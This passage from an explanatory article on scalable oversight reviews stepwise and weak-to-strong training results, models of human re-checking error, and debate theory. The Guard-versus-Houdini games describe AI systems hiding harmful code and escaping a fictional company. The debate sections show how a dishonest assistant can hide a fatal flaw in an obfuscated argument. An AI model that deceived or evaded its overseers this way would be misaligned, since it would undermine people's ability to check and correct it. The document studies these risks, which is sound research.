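
Wang and colleagues derive a general formula for the best number:

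T* = max{ L/Δmax , Õ((1/(1 + Δmax√n))^(2/3)) }

L is the distance from the first domain to the last, and Δmax is the largest average step a developer will accept. The first quantity, L/Δmax, is the fewest steps that can cover the distance. If L is 12 units and steps may average at most 3 units, that is four steps. The second is the number of steps beyond which the benefit of more data no longer outweighs the added pseudo-label error. Without the omitted factors, it is always less than 1, so the formula would give the fewest steps allowed. Those factors can be large for neural networks, which means the number could be higher but also that nobody can calculate it in advance.

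Experiments show the same general shape. Wang and colleagues trained models on four datasets, varying the numbers of steps and examples and repeating each run 20 times. The datasets were Portraits, the rotated digits, digits whose brightness shifted, and records of forest plots sorted by distance from water. On all four, error on the final domain fell and then rose as they added steps.

The additive ceiling allows less error over long chains than the exponential one, but it is less useful for comparing steps with a leap. Several short distances can't add up to less than the direct distance between the two ends, so TΔ is never smaller for a chain of steps than for one leap. In this formula the only advantage of steps is the extra data. Extra data can't fully explain the rotated digits result, where one leap gave 33% accuracy and steps gave 88%, although both methods used equally many unlabelled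 images. The margin argument explains that result better, even though its ceilings are looser.

According to the theory, anyone who can choose the intermediate tasks should choose ones along the shortest path from the first task to the last, and He and colleagues add that these tasks should be evenly spaced. For a company that wants its assistant to progress from short payment programs to long ones, video games would be a poor intermediate step. Where intermediate examples are missing, He and colleagues generate artificial ones between the domains they have, and report that this improves accuracy, especially when real ones are scarce.

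### Moving every task a little

Developers could also try to move gradually by mixing easy tasks with very hard ones. They might begin with a batch of only easy tasks, replace 5% of it with very hard ones, then 10%, and so on until only hard tasks remained. Each batch would closely resemble the one before it.

Kumar and colleagues tried this with the rotated digits. In each of twenty steps, they replaced another 5% of the nearly upright images with images turned by 55 to 60 degrees. The final model scored 33.5%, compared with 33.0% for one large shift. When every image instead turned a little further at each step, the model scored 87.9%.

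Mixing fails because the model has learned nothing about the hard examples before it labels them. It labels the first images turned by 20 or 40 degrees as badly as it would in one large shift, and then learns from those labels. The upright images in the same batch don't correct the errors. Likewise, adding a few programs of a million lines each to a set of 200-line programs is not a small step.

Average accuracy can hide the problem. A model that is right on 97% of upright images and 32% of tilted ones scores about 94% on the first mixed batch. A developer who required 90% accuracy to move up a level would let the model continue.

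This is why ρ measures the greatest distance that any example has to move. An average can hide a large shift in a few examples. Turning 5% of the images by 55 degrees gives an average shift of 2.75 degrees, the same as turning every image by 2.75 degrees. The theory of Wang and colleagues permits several measures of distance, the simplest of which is an average of this kind. With that measure, their formula can't distinguish the path that worked from the one that failed.

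To extend checkability, developers would therefore need to ask whether each of the hardest tasks in every new batch closely resembles a task the assistant already handles.

### Assumptions that may fail for checkability

The researchers knew the right order in advance because photographs have dates and rotated digits have angles. Tasks that people want to check have no such scale. A 400-line program that handles one request at a time may be easier to judge than a 100-line program in which many requests compete for the same data. Ordering programs by length would therefore make some steps go backward and others larger than they appear. Wang and colleagues mention a method by Chen and Chao that works out the order of the domains and still performs well, so the order doesn't always have to be known in advance. But such a method still needs the examples to lie along a path.

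The theory also needs examples at every level. This requirement is easier to meet because the examples don't need labels, but some levels may have no tasks. Forecasts for one, two and five years lie between forecasting next month's unemployment and forecasting a tax's effect in ten years. It's much less obvious what lies between judging whether a proof is valid and judging whether a research direction is worthwhile. Artificial examples could fill a gap between two sets of images, but an artificial research problem halfway between two real ones may not mean anything.

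The theory also assumes, but can't show, that some model of the permitted kind does well at every level. The term α* expresses this assumption in the formulas. If no available assistant can tell good work from bad at level five, the labels for level six will be poor however small the step is.

Kumar and colleagues also assume that the proportion of examples in each class stays the same. This assumption will probably fail if the classes are "correct output" and "faulty output", because AI systems tend to make more mistakes on harder tasks. An assistant trained on programs of which 5% are faulty may be badly calibrated when 30% are.

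Finally, nobody in these experiments was trying to fool the classifier; fashions changed between 1935 and 1969 for unrelated reasons. But the outputs of an AI system trained on its judge's approval will tend to move towards whatever the judge gets wrong. The margin theorem covers even the worst possible shift within its limit, including one chosen by an opponent. It gives no protection beyond that limit, and nothing in this kind of training keeps the shifts within it.

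### When people check again at every step

In the theory above, errors pass from one model to the next without correction. If people re-check the assistant's work at every step, they can remove some of its errors, though they also add their own. A simple model of this uses only the catch rate q0 and the retention rate q1.

Let e be the fraction of tasks on which the current assistant is wrong. On those tasks, people fail to correct it with probability 1 − q0. On the rest, they turn a right answer into a wrong one with probability 1 − q1. The error in their verdicts is therefore e × (1 − q0) + (1 − e) × (1 − q1), which simplifies to

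next error = (1 − q1) + (q1 − q0) × current error

Assume that the next assistant learns to be wrong exactly as often as the verdicts it was trained on, and that the rates stay the same from step to step. If q1 is greater than q0, repeated steps then bring the error steadily towards a resting point, where it no longer changes:

resting error = (1 − q1)/(1 − q1 + q0)

Some rates for the formula come from the experiment by Shi and colleagues, in which crowd workers judged safety-related questions with and without AI help, and others come from the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues.

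| Rates from | Catch rate | Retention rate | Resting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi et al., no help | 36.7% | 76.3% | 39% |
| Shi et al., candidate answers | 20.6% | 83.6% | 44% |
| Jain et al., no help | 61.5% | 71.3% | 32% |
| Jain et al., quotations without a verdict | 64.0% | 79.3% | 24% |

These resting points are an illustration, not a finding of either paper. Neither team trained a new assistant on people's verdicts, and the figures from Shi and colleagues don't establish the effect of the help. The two experiments used different kinds of question, so rows are comparable only within the same experiment.

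Repetition can enlarge a small difference. In a single round of the experiment by Shi and colleagues, people were wrong on 37.5% of questions without help and 38.3% with candidate answers, a gap of less than one point. At the resting points, the gap is five points. The unaided resting point needs some caution, because people who never see the assistant's answers can't be influenced by them. Their error would probably stay near 37.5% on the same questions however good or bad the assistant became.

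Early steps could also be misleading. Suppose the first assistant is wrong on only 5% of tasks and people see its candidate answers. With the rates above, their verdicts would be wrong about 20% of the time at the first step, then 29%, 34% and 38%. They would do better than people working alone for the first three steps and slightly worse at the fourth.

The resting point depends only on the ratio of q0 to 1 − q1, which compares how often people correct wrong answers with how often they spoil right ones. Candidate answers lowered this ratio from about 1.5 to 1.3, while quotations raised it from about 2.1 to 3.1. A resting error of 5% requires a ratio of 19. A checker could reach that by correcting 95% of wrong answers and spoiling 5% of right ones, or by correcting only 38% and spoiling 2%. Spoiling right answers matters more here than when a company is deciding which outputs to approve,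 because each wrong verdict becomes a wrong label for the next assistant.

Under the exponential ceiling, self-labelling at least doubles old errors at every step, whereas re-checking carries over only a fraction q1 − q0 of them, which is 63% for the candidate answers and 15% for the quotations. But re-checking also adds new human errors, equal to 1 − q1. Poor checkers could therefore make the labels worse when the assistant is already very accurate and the steps are small. For example, if an assistant is wrong on 2% of tasks, checkers who turn 16% of its right answers into wrong ones will produce much worse labels than the assistant would have produced alone.

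Dividing each review into smaller parts might improve checking. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) models how reliably people carry out a check, depending on their effort, their expertise and how demanding the check is. Smaller checks are easier but introduce new sources of error. The paper identifies conditions under which a series of small checks can be certified as reliable when one large check on the same budget can't. For example, suppose a person gets one large check right 80% of the time. Ten small checks that all have to be right, each with an independent 99% chance, succeed about 90% of the time. If each has only a 97% chance, they succeed about 74% of the time, so the large check is more reliable.

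### Harder tasks and errors that nobody can see

The resting points assume that the tasks stay equally difficult, but the procedure is meant to make them harder. Suppose each move to harder tasks adds five percentage points to the assistant's error before people see its answers. The resting error then rises from 44% to 53% with candidate answers, but only from 24% to 25% with quotations. The more people rely on the assistant's answers, the more of the added error they pass on. Harder tasks would probably also lower q0 and q1, in which case the error would have no fixed resting point and could rise at every step.

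Assuming a constant catch rate is optimistic even if difficulty never changes. It implies that people have a new chance of noticing each remaining error every time they check, but there may be some kinds of error they never notice. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) analyses a training loop with this problem. A fixed verifier checks a student model's answers, and a teacher handles the ones it rejects. Training on the corrections reduces the errors the verifier can detect and leaves the rest.

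Suppose the student is wrong on 20% of tasks, and the verifier can detect three-quarters of those errors. Over many rounds, the detectable errors shrink from 15% of tasks towards zero, while the undetectable 5% remain. The student has improved greatly, but the verifier now catches almost none of its errors, down from 75%, because those left are the ones it can't detect. If developers also train the student on the answers that the verifier accepted, they teach it to repeat those errors.

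This result depends on there being no generalization spillover, the paper's term for cases where what the student learns from visible corrections also fixes invisible errors. For instance, a model that learns to handle simultaneous refund requests might also stop making a related mistake that no reviewer would have noticed. The formulas can't be used to determine how often this happens, because it depends on what a particular model learns from a particular set of labels.

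## What happened when models were trained from easier to harder tasks in steps?

The experiments closest to the stepwise proposal replace human checkers with models, which supply most of the labels. This makes it practical to run chains of dozens of steps. The researchers hold back the right answers to measure how far each chain gets. These experiments mostly test self-labelling, so they are weak evidence about what people could check with AI help.

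### Chess puzzles and a chain of larger models

In 2023 Burns and colleagues built a chain in which each step trained a larger model, while the tasks stayed equally hard. A small model learned from correct answers to choose the best move in a chess puzzle. It then labelled other puzzles for a larger model, which labelled puzzles for an even larger one. The chain had two intermediate models between the weakest and the strongest. For comparison, the weakest model also labelled puzzles for the strongest directly.

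They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it learns from correct answers. If the supervisor scores 40% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 60% has recovered half the gap.

Chess students trained in one leap could recover more than 40% of the gap when they were only a little larger than their supervisor. They recovered almost nothing with the smallest supervisors, and for any given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share. Training in a chain worked better, especially for the largest students. Accuracy kept rising with student size when students were trained in a chain, but levelled off when they were trained in one leap.

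In preliminary experiments outside chess, the chain brought only small improvements on language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, and none when the models had to predict which of several ChatGPT replies a person would prefer. Burns and colleagues think this makes sense, because steps should help when students recover more across small gaps than large ones. That was true in chess, but on the other tasks students recovered about as much, or more, across large gaps.

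When the task was predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the gap was small. Training in steps therefore had little improvement to build on. This is discouraging for the stepwise proposal, because predicting people's preferences is much closer to what a reward model does than solving chess puzzles is.

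On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that adding steps helped much less than rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this change raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% without intermediate steps.

### Passing on only the labels that look reliable

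In a simple chain, each student model trains on all of the previous model's labels, including the wrong ones. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate whether each of the weak model's answers was correct. Its input is the weak model's internal activity at the end of an answer, and it was trained on questions with known answers. The student then trains only on the answers with the highest estimates. In chess, about 95% of the answers that passed this filter were correct.

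On general-knowledge questions, a teacher that scored 52.6% supervised a student more than twenty times its size. The student scored 79.4% before this training and 87.1% after training on the teacher's filtered labels, about the same as the 87.0% it reached with correct labels. Training on the unfiltered labels raised its score to 86.0%, so most of the gain came from the weak labels themselves rather than the filtering.

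The filter also worked when it was trained on different questions from the ones the teacher was labelling. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on a standard set of mathematics problems and applied it to another set, where 69% of the answers it kept were correct. The student's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, rose from 10.9% to 22.0% with filtered labels, compared with 19.6% with unfiltered labels and 22.9% with correct ones. The filter became less reliable when the form of the task changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess moves.

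They also used each trained student as the next teacher. They report that gains built up along this chain and that, as the students became larger, it outperformed direct training by the weakest model. Training in steps has now outperformed direct training in two separate projects, though the second needed known answers to train its filter.

Weak teachers can also help a stronger model learn when a separate verifier checks its answers. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), four small specialist models guided one stronger student, which reached their level with 55% fewer training updates than reinforcement learning on the mixed tasks. The student eventually outperformed all four. But the rewards came from a verifier, so the result is about learning faster on checkable tasks.

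### Sums with more digits and mazes with longer paths

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the model the same size and made the tasks harder. They first trained a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on millions of short problems with correct answers. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 slightly longer problems and trained on its own uncorrected answers together with the earlier data.

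| Task | Correct answers supplied up to | Filter | How far the model got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, digits written in reverse | 16 digits | None | Near-perfect at 100 digits |
| Copying or reversing a string | 10 digits | None | Perfect beyond 120 digits, after about 100 rounds |
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | Length | Over 98% correct up to 70 digits, after 60 rounds |
| Multiplication with working shown | 5 × 5 digits | Length and majority vote | Near-perfect at 9 × 9 digits, after 31 rounds |
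| Shortest path through a maze | 9 moves | Majority vote | Successful up to 30 moves |

Reversed addition is easier for these models because they can add the last digits first and carry as they go. Going from 16 digits to 100, one extra digit at a time, took 84 rounds of self-labelling. In theory, errors in this kind of training can at most double each round. At that rate, a starting error of one in a billion would have passed 50% after 29 rounds. Actual results on this very regular task were evidently far from that worst case.

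The harder tasks needed filtering. Without it, accuracy on ordinary addition fell after a few rounds and then collapsed, accuracy on mazes did the same as the paths grew longer, and accuracy on multiplying two six-digit numbers reached only 13.7% after seven rounds.

One filter removes answers much shorter than the longest answer in the same batch. It works because models tend to drop digits or skip steps in their working on unusually long problems, which leaves the answer too short. The other filter is a majority vote. For multiplication, Lee and colleagues trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed on it. When the models multiplied a five-digit number by a six-digit one, they were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct.

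Neither filter requires the correct answer, but both depend on what the errors are like. The length filter works only if wrong answers are short, so it wouldn't catch a convincing flaw in a long program. The vote works only if the five models make different mistakes. On the mazes, it performed about as well as an outside program that checked the path, probably because a maze has many wrong paths and three models are unlikely to choose the same one.

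The size of each step mattered too. A model that could multiply two five-digit numbers did badly when the researchers moved it straight to two six-digit numbers. They had to lengthen one number at a time, starting with a six-digit number multiplied by a one-digit number.

Later steps could be larger. In reversed addition and copying, each round increased the number of extra digits the model could handle before its accuracy fell below 99%. When the researchers used all of those lengths in the next round, the range grew much faster. For multiplication, a similar schedule reached 10 × 10 digits in 19 rounds instead of 41. But they chose the lengths using the model's true accuracy, which they note usually isn't available in practice.

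### What the wrong answers did

When too many wrong answers got through, they set off what Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche. Mistakes in the answers for one length made the model worse at the next, which produced still more mistakes.

One study tested how much error a model could tolerate by adding wrong answers to its training data for reversed addition and continuing for five more rounds. The model's performance held up until the errors reached a certain level, then collapsed. Errors that imitated the model's own mistakes, such as missing digits near the end, did more damage than random numbers of the right length. The model also tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than after five.

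The researchers trained ten models on sums of up to ten digits and tested them on eleven-digit sums. Models that scored below 98% on these got worse as they trained on more of their own eleven-digit answers. So a model that was wrong only a few times in a hundred could be too unreliable to label the training data for its own next step. By comparison, people in the fact-checking experiments were still wrong on more than a quarter of the difficult sentences, even with the best-supported form of help.

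Further rounds of training didn't correct old mistakes either. The model became less accurate on the 19-digit sums it had mislabelled as training continued, so repeated exposure seems to have reinforced the errors. The model could still progress to longer sums, apparently by treating the wrong answers as exceptions. Good performance at a new level therefore doesn't show that the labels from earlier levels were correct.

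### R-Zero and questions that a model writes for itself

Lee and colleagues could make a sum harder by adding a digit. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model write the harder questions. They made two copies of the model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver attempts each question ten times, and its most common answer is treated as the correct one (the pseudo-label).

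If p is the share of attempts that match the most common answer, the Challenger's reward, before a penalty for repetition, is

reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

The Challenger gets a reward of 1 for a question on which half of the Solver's answers agree, but only 0.2 for one on which nine out of ten agree. The Solver then trains on questions for which between three and seven of its ten answers agreed. As the Solver improves, the Challenger has to find new questions on which the Solver's answers differ.

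In the multiplication experiment, Lee and colleagues used a majority vote to keep the answers with the most agreement, because those were most likely to be correct. Huang and colleagues instead discarded questions with high agreement as too easy. Their Solver therefore learns from questions near the limit of its ability, where its most common answer is also less likely to be correct.

After each of three rounds they sampled 200 questions and compared the pseudo-labels with answers from GPT-4o, which they treated as always correct.

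| Questions written in | Correct pseudo-labels | Score of the first-round Solver | Score of the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 79% | 59.0% | 48.0% |
| Round 2 | 69% | 53.0% | 52.5% |
| Round 3 | 63% | 47.0% | 44.0% |

The questions became harder for the first-round Solver, and the labels became less accurate. But the untrained model found the second set easier than the first, so difficulty didn't rise steadily for every model.

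Training still helped at first. On standard mathematics tests, a model with four billion parameters improved from 42.6 to 48.1 in the first round, then to 48.4 and 49.1 in the next two, before falling to 46.5 in the fourth. The first round produced 5.5 of the 6.5 points gained before the decline. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round. Larger models also declined, but after more rounds.

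Huang and colleagues also tried training the Solver on questions from a Challenger that hadn't learned to target its weaknesses. The four-billion-parameter model averaged 45.0, compared with 49.9 for the full method. Questions matched to the Solver's level were therefore useful, even with imperfect labels. This is the closest R-Zero comes to comparing gradual training with going straight to harder questions, as nobody tried the Solver on third-round questions without the earlier rounds.

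### Ten rounds instead of three

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero for ten rounds. The model's average on seven mathematics tests peaked at 49.1 in round three and had fallen to 34.6 by round ten. It had started at 46.2, so ten rounds of training on its own work left it much worse than no training at all. (The two teams' scores aren't directly comparable, because the same untrained model scored 42.6 in the original tests.)

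Many of the questions had stopped making sense, for example because they lacked necessary information or contained contradictory assumptions. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model, judged 76.5% of the first-round questions valid, but only 39.5% of the fifth-round ones. Among the fifth-round questions that passed the filter, the share was even lower, at 27.6%. The filter selects questions on which the Solver's answers disagree, and a broken question can cause disagreement just as a hard one does.

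Huang and colleagues had expected the filter to remove badly posed questions, because it discards those on which the Solver's answers rarely agree. In their own three-round test, the mathematics average was 49.1 with the filter and 47.4 without it. The filter can improve training overall even if it raises the share of badly posed questions.

To test whether the invalid questions hurt training, Li and colleagues trained the same model separately on two versions of a 1,273-question set. In one version, 507 questions were invalid. In the other, GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired those questions while trying to keep their difficulty the same. The model scored 46.5 after training on the version with invalid questions and 49.9 after training on the repaired version.

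The Challenger's questions had also become more repetitive. The five most common types made up 17% of the training questions in round one and 69% in round five. R-Zero penalises questions that use similar words, but the Challenger could change the wording or the numbers and still ask for essentially the same calculation, so a training set can look varied while covering less of the subject.

By round ten, R-Zero's most common answer was right on only 2% of the valid questions it wrote. These answers served as the Solver's training labels, so the Solver was learning almost entirely from wrong labels.

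Li and colleagues' method, R-Quest, keeps the loop but adds two checks. Before the first round, the Solver learns from examples labelled by GPT-5.6 Sol how to reject invalid questions. A frozen copy of the original model compares questions and rejects repeats. With both checks, the mathematics average stayed above R-Zero's best score in every round and reached 51.9 in the tenth. Performance still collapsed in the later rounds without the validity check, but without the check for repeats it declined more gently and stayed above the untrained model's score.

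In round ten, the most common answer, which R-Quest used as its label, was right on about 55% of valid questions, yet R-Quest's test scores were still holding up. As in the chains of larger models, a student can apparently learn something useful from a mixture of right and wrong labels. R-Quest's check on questions was also strict. In a test with one attempt per question, the tenth-round Solver rejected 86% of invalid questions, but its published scores imply that it also rejected about 40% of valid ones. That loss is acceptable when the Challenger can write thousands more questions, but a company with only a few real tasks at the next level of difficulty may not be able to discard so many.

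R-Quest needs no outside model once the rounds begin, but it depends on what the Solver learned from GPT-5.6 Sol at the start. A tenth of the data in each round comes from that original set, so that the Solver doesn't lose the skill. Its self-labelling therefore still relies on a stronger judge. People who want to go beyond what they can check wouldn't have such a judge, though they could label the validity of easier questions themselves.

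*D²Evo* (2026) reports that R-Zero's questions soon stop getting harder, while a method that ties its questions to existing data keeps producing harder ones. When R-Zero's questions do get harder, the change can be abrupt. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) reports that the Solver's measured accuracy drops sharply every time a new batch of questions arrives.

### A contest between overseer and opponent

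The models in these experiments had no reason to deceive their supervisors, but Engels and colleagues study the case where a model does. They treat each step of nested oversight, in which each approved model oversees the next, as a game between the overseer, called the Guard, and a usually more capable model, called the Houdini, which tries to escape oversight.

They rate both sides with Elo scores, the system that chess players use. The chance that the Guard wins one game is

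p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G and H are the two players' scores at that particular game. A player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues also give every model a general score, based on people's votes between chatbot replies, and estimate how skill at each game rises with it.

More steps make each opponent easier to beat, but the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the final Houdini is 800 general points above the first Guard, and a point of general ability adds a point of skill to both roles. The formula then gives these results:

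| Steps | Overall success if the Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini | Overall success if it has no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 23% | under 0.01% |

If overseeing an equally capable system is easier than deceiving its overseer, four steps work best. They are more than three times as likely to succeed as a single step, but they still fail two times in three. Without that advantage, every added step lowers the chance of success, and Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best.

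They tested language models in four games. In the debate game, a model acts as the judge. In the code-auditing game, one model hides a harmful function in a program and another tries to notice it. In the social game Mafia, five villagers must identify one hidden enemy through discussion. In the wargame, a model tries to escape from a fictional AI company. The researchers used results from the single games to calculate how often a chain with the best number of steps would succeed when the final Houdini was 400 general points above the first Guard.

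| Game | Calculated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Code auditing | 10.0% |
| Wargame | 9.4% |

On the general scale, a gap of 400 points means that people should prefer the stronger model's reply about ten times out of eleven. Wider gaps make success even less likely. A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time in debate, so its figure is less impressive than it looks beside the others. One encouraging result was that stronger judges did better in debate, while stronger debaters were no harder to judge.

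The code-auditing figure is less certain than it looks. In the games, even the strongest attackers barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest auditors. The 10% presumably comes from extending the fitted trend to stronger attackers than any in the experiment. But stronger attackers did better mainly because more of their hidden functions worked, not because the working ones were harder to spot. That improvement must slow once nearly all the functions work, so the trend may exaggerate the danger from more capable attackers. On the other hand, the harmful functions were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people.

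The calculation also treats the steps as independent. In a real chain, if a Guard wrongly approved one model, an opponent would make the next decision and all later results would be worthless. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors grow or shrink. They didn't train any model on a Guard's verdicts, so their results are about detecting deception. The other chains test whether skill passes from one model to the next.

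### Known answers and ready-made scales of difficulty

In all of these experiments the researchers could tell when a chain had failed, and they often used that knowledge to improve it. Burns and colleagues compared their student models with the correct answers many times while developing their methods, although they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks to limit the effect. Li and colleagues report each method's best round on the tests. Anyone who ran R-Zero on questions without known answers wouldn't know to stop at round three. The Solver's agreement with itself would be a poor warning, because the Challenger keeps looking for questions on which the Solver's answers split evenly, whether the Solver is improving or getting worse.

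Most of the tasks also came with a ready-made scale of difficulty, such as the number of digits in a sum or moves in a maze, just as the yearbook photographs came with dates. R-Zero had to measure difficulty by how much the Solver's answers disagreed with each other, which couldn't separate hard questions from meaningless ones. Lee and colleagues say that defining difficulty remains an open problem even for mathematics and ordinary language tasks.

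The longest successful chains, like the book summaries, involved the same task at every level. Adding two 100-digit numbers takes the same operation as adding two 16-digit numbers, repeated more times. Even in arithmetic, the chain could start only if the model could already solve problems slightly harder than those it had learned from. When Lee and colleagues had a model multiply without writing out its working, it couldn't do so, and self-training didn't help.

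Few of these experiments concern the skill of judging, which is what a chain of assistants would have to extend. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues in which a reward model trained on easier mathematics problems was also useful for training on harder ones. That study involved only a single step from easier to harder problems, in a subject where answers are either right or wrong. For the ChatGPT replies, intermediate steps brought no improvement. Huang and colleagues expect their method to have difficulty with creative writing and dialogue, because those tasks lack a clear standard of correctness.

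## On which tasks could the extension stop?

Better filters or smaller steps might have kept some of the self-training chains going. But a chain can also stop because of the task, or because of how a person and an assistant work together. Developers could then train every assistant well and still reach a stall, where another round adds nothing to the checkable range.

### Limits that repetition can't cross

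Christiano uses the word obstruction for a limit that a given way of amplifying a system can never get past. Take all the systems that someone might build, and divide them into a lower group, L, and a higher group, H. The division is an obstruction if

for every A in L and every C in H, A⁺ is not at least as good as C

Here A⁺ is again the amplified version of A. A chain of repeated amplification that starts in L can then never leave it.

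Where an obstruction occurs depends on both the task and the method of amplification. A method that gives the person more time, or a better way to split questions, may not meet one at the same point.

In Christiano's first example, one person's brain holds a random rule that assigns "yes" or "no" to every sequence of zeros and ones. The only way to learn an answer is to read the sequence aloud to that person, one digit per second. If a round of amplification lasts one day, or 86,400 seconds, no round is long enough to get the answer for a sequence of more than 86,400 digits. Later rounds start with an assistant that knows more answers for shorter sequences, but because the rule is random, those answers don't help predict the answers for longer ones. Week-long rounds would only raise the limit to 604,800 digits.

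Knowledge of what people value may be a realistic case. Christiano suggests that working out someone's values could require long reflection by that person, or research on the brain, and so take much longer than a day. He doesn't think this matters much, because a system with only a basic grasp of what people want could stay under their control and learn the rest later, though it might have to be very cautious in the meantime. Real preferences also have patterns, so a lawyer who knows what a client thought of fifty short contracts can guess something about a long one, which is impossible with a random rule.

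In his second example, which is harder to dismiss, a large staff has to write a very good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Each person works for one day and has never encountered calculus. Nobody can learn the theory in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread over many people, none of whom understands the theory individually. But somebody still has to write each sentence and judge whether it explains the theory correctly.

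This example applies to any number of rounds. The assistant in the second round stands in for people who each answered questions for a day, and the assistant in the third round stands in for people helped by those people. Christiano can therefore describe the whole chain as one enormous arrangement of day-long work sessions. If no such arrangement could produce the textbook, more rounds won't help.

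### Notes, tools and longer training

The staff could keep shared notes. Christiano describes a version in which they have a large external memory, can run programs on it, and can send each other pointers to parts of it. A message can then refer to far more material than one person could read. This solves the storage problem, but someone who opens a note about curved spacetime still has only a day to make sense of it.

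Tools can replace some of the understanding needed to check work. Someone who knows no calculus can run a proof checker on a derivation and learn whether every step follows. They can't use it to find out whether a chapter would confuse students or whether the author chose a helpful example.

The most direct reply is to drop the one-day limit. Real reviewers don't forget everything overnight, and people learn general relativity in a few years. A company that needs reviewers with a rare skill can train them, at considerable cost. Dropping the limit removes the obstruction for any idea a person can learn, but not for one that would take several lifetimes.

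A trained model might also get past the limit because it had already learned calculus from textbooks. But its ability would then come from earlier training and generalization, so the people in the chain would be relying on knowledge they hadn't checked.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Even a reviewer who understands every step of an argument may not know which step to look at. In the debate about prime numbers described earlier, Bob could always point to the false count because he could count the primes himself. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that real debaters often can't point to the false step.

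In one set of experiments, people debated physics questions in front of judges who found such questions hard. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even though both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong. Researchers call such an argument an obfuscated argument.

Suppose a dishonest assistant claims that a payment program is safe to run. Its honest opponent knows that this is false, because a trial run lost money, but doesn't know why. The assistant picks a related statement that neither of them can settle, and makes two claims:

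1. The program locks each account while changing it.
2. If the program locks each account while changing it, the program is safe to run.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If the program locks accounts, claim 2 is false, because the program is unsafe anyway. If it doesn't, claim 1 is false, and claim 2 counts as true under the usual rules of logic because its "if" part never applies. The opponent can only say that one of the claims must be wrong.

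The assistant can defend each claim with two more of the same kind, then defend those, and so on. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. A judge who checks 100 of them at random will find the false one about 10% of the time and will otherwise see only correct claims.

An honest argument can look much the same. A correct proof may depend on a thousand steps, and a dishonest critic can claim that one of them is wrong without knowing which. In both cases the judge finds almost every step sound, while one debater insists there is a flaw somewhere. If the judge accepts such arguments until someone finds the flaw, the payment program gets through, but if the judge rejects them, the correct proof is thrown out too.

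More effort by the honest debater may not help. Barnes and Christiano use the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but nobody knows its prime factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factors below some number X and that it has none above X. If the honest debater could reliably tell which claim was false, they could use the same skill to factor RSA-2048, which people have long tried and failed to do.

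The earlier theorem that a fast judge could settle every problem in PSPACE assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with realistic debaters, people can trust little more than the arguments the debaters could write out in full. These could still be far longer than anyone could read. But Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no argument that is short enough for the debaters to write out, or robust enough to survive a few errors.

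Experts often know that something is true without an argument that a layperson could check, because they rely on concepts and instincts built up over years. An AI system may be in a similar position. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a line of reasoning can be short in the system's own terms but impossibly long in terms a person can judge. Barnes and Christiano expect the same problem with iterated amplification, where a person might split a question into parts that the model can't answer.

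It is unclear how often this happens outside physics questions. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws in these arguments, the researchers replied that they hadn't tested this systematically. An expert might also suspect that an argument is flawed without finding the error. That helps only if the expert can explain the suspicion to the judge, which is difficult when it rests on a feeling that the approach is messy.

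### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into smaller claims, and the estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She splits that claim in turn, and the process repeats until a person judges a claim directly.

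Alice earns points for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's error, and she earns more when the error is larger. Suppose she splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Alice will most likely pick a true part, where Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that part into ten and picks a true one again, his estimate will be off by about one percentage point, so she can't gain much from a flaw that she can't find herself.

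In a code review, Bob might suspect that a single enormous function contains bugs and give low probabilities to Alice's claims about it. She would need to supply enough tests to convince him even if he doubted any one of them.

This makes it possible for a doubtful Bob to defeat correct arguments too. To rule that out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require Alice's argument to be stable. Let ε (the Greek letter epsilon) be the greatest chance that the answer to any one of the smaller claims is wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if

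chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

however the errors are related to each other. (This ρ has nothing to do with the ρ that measured the shift between domains.) A small ρ means that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubt about the whole.

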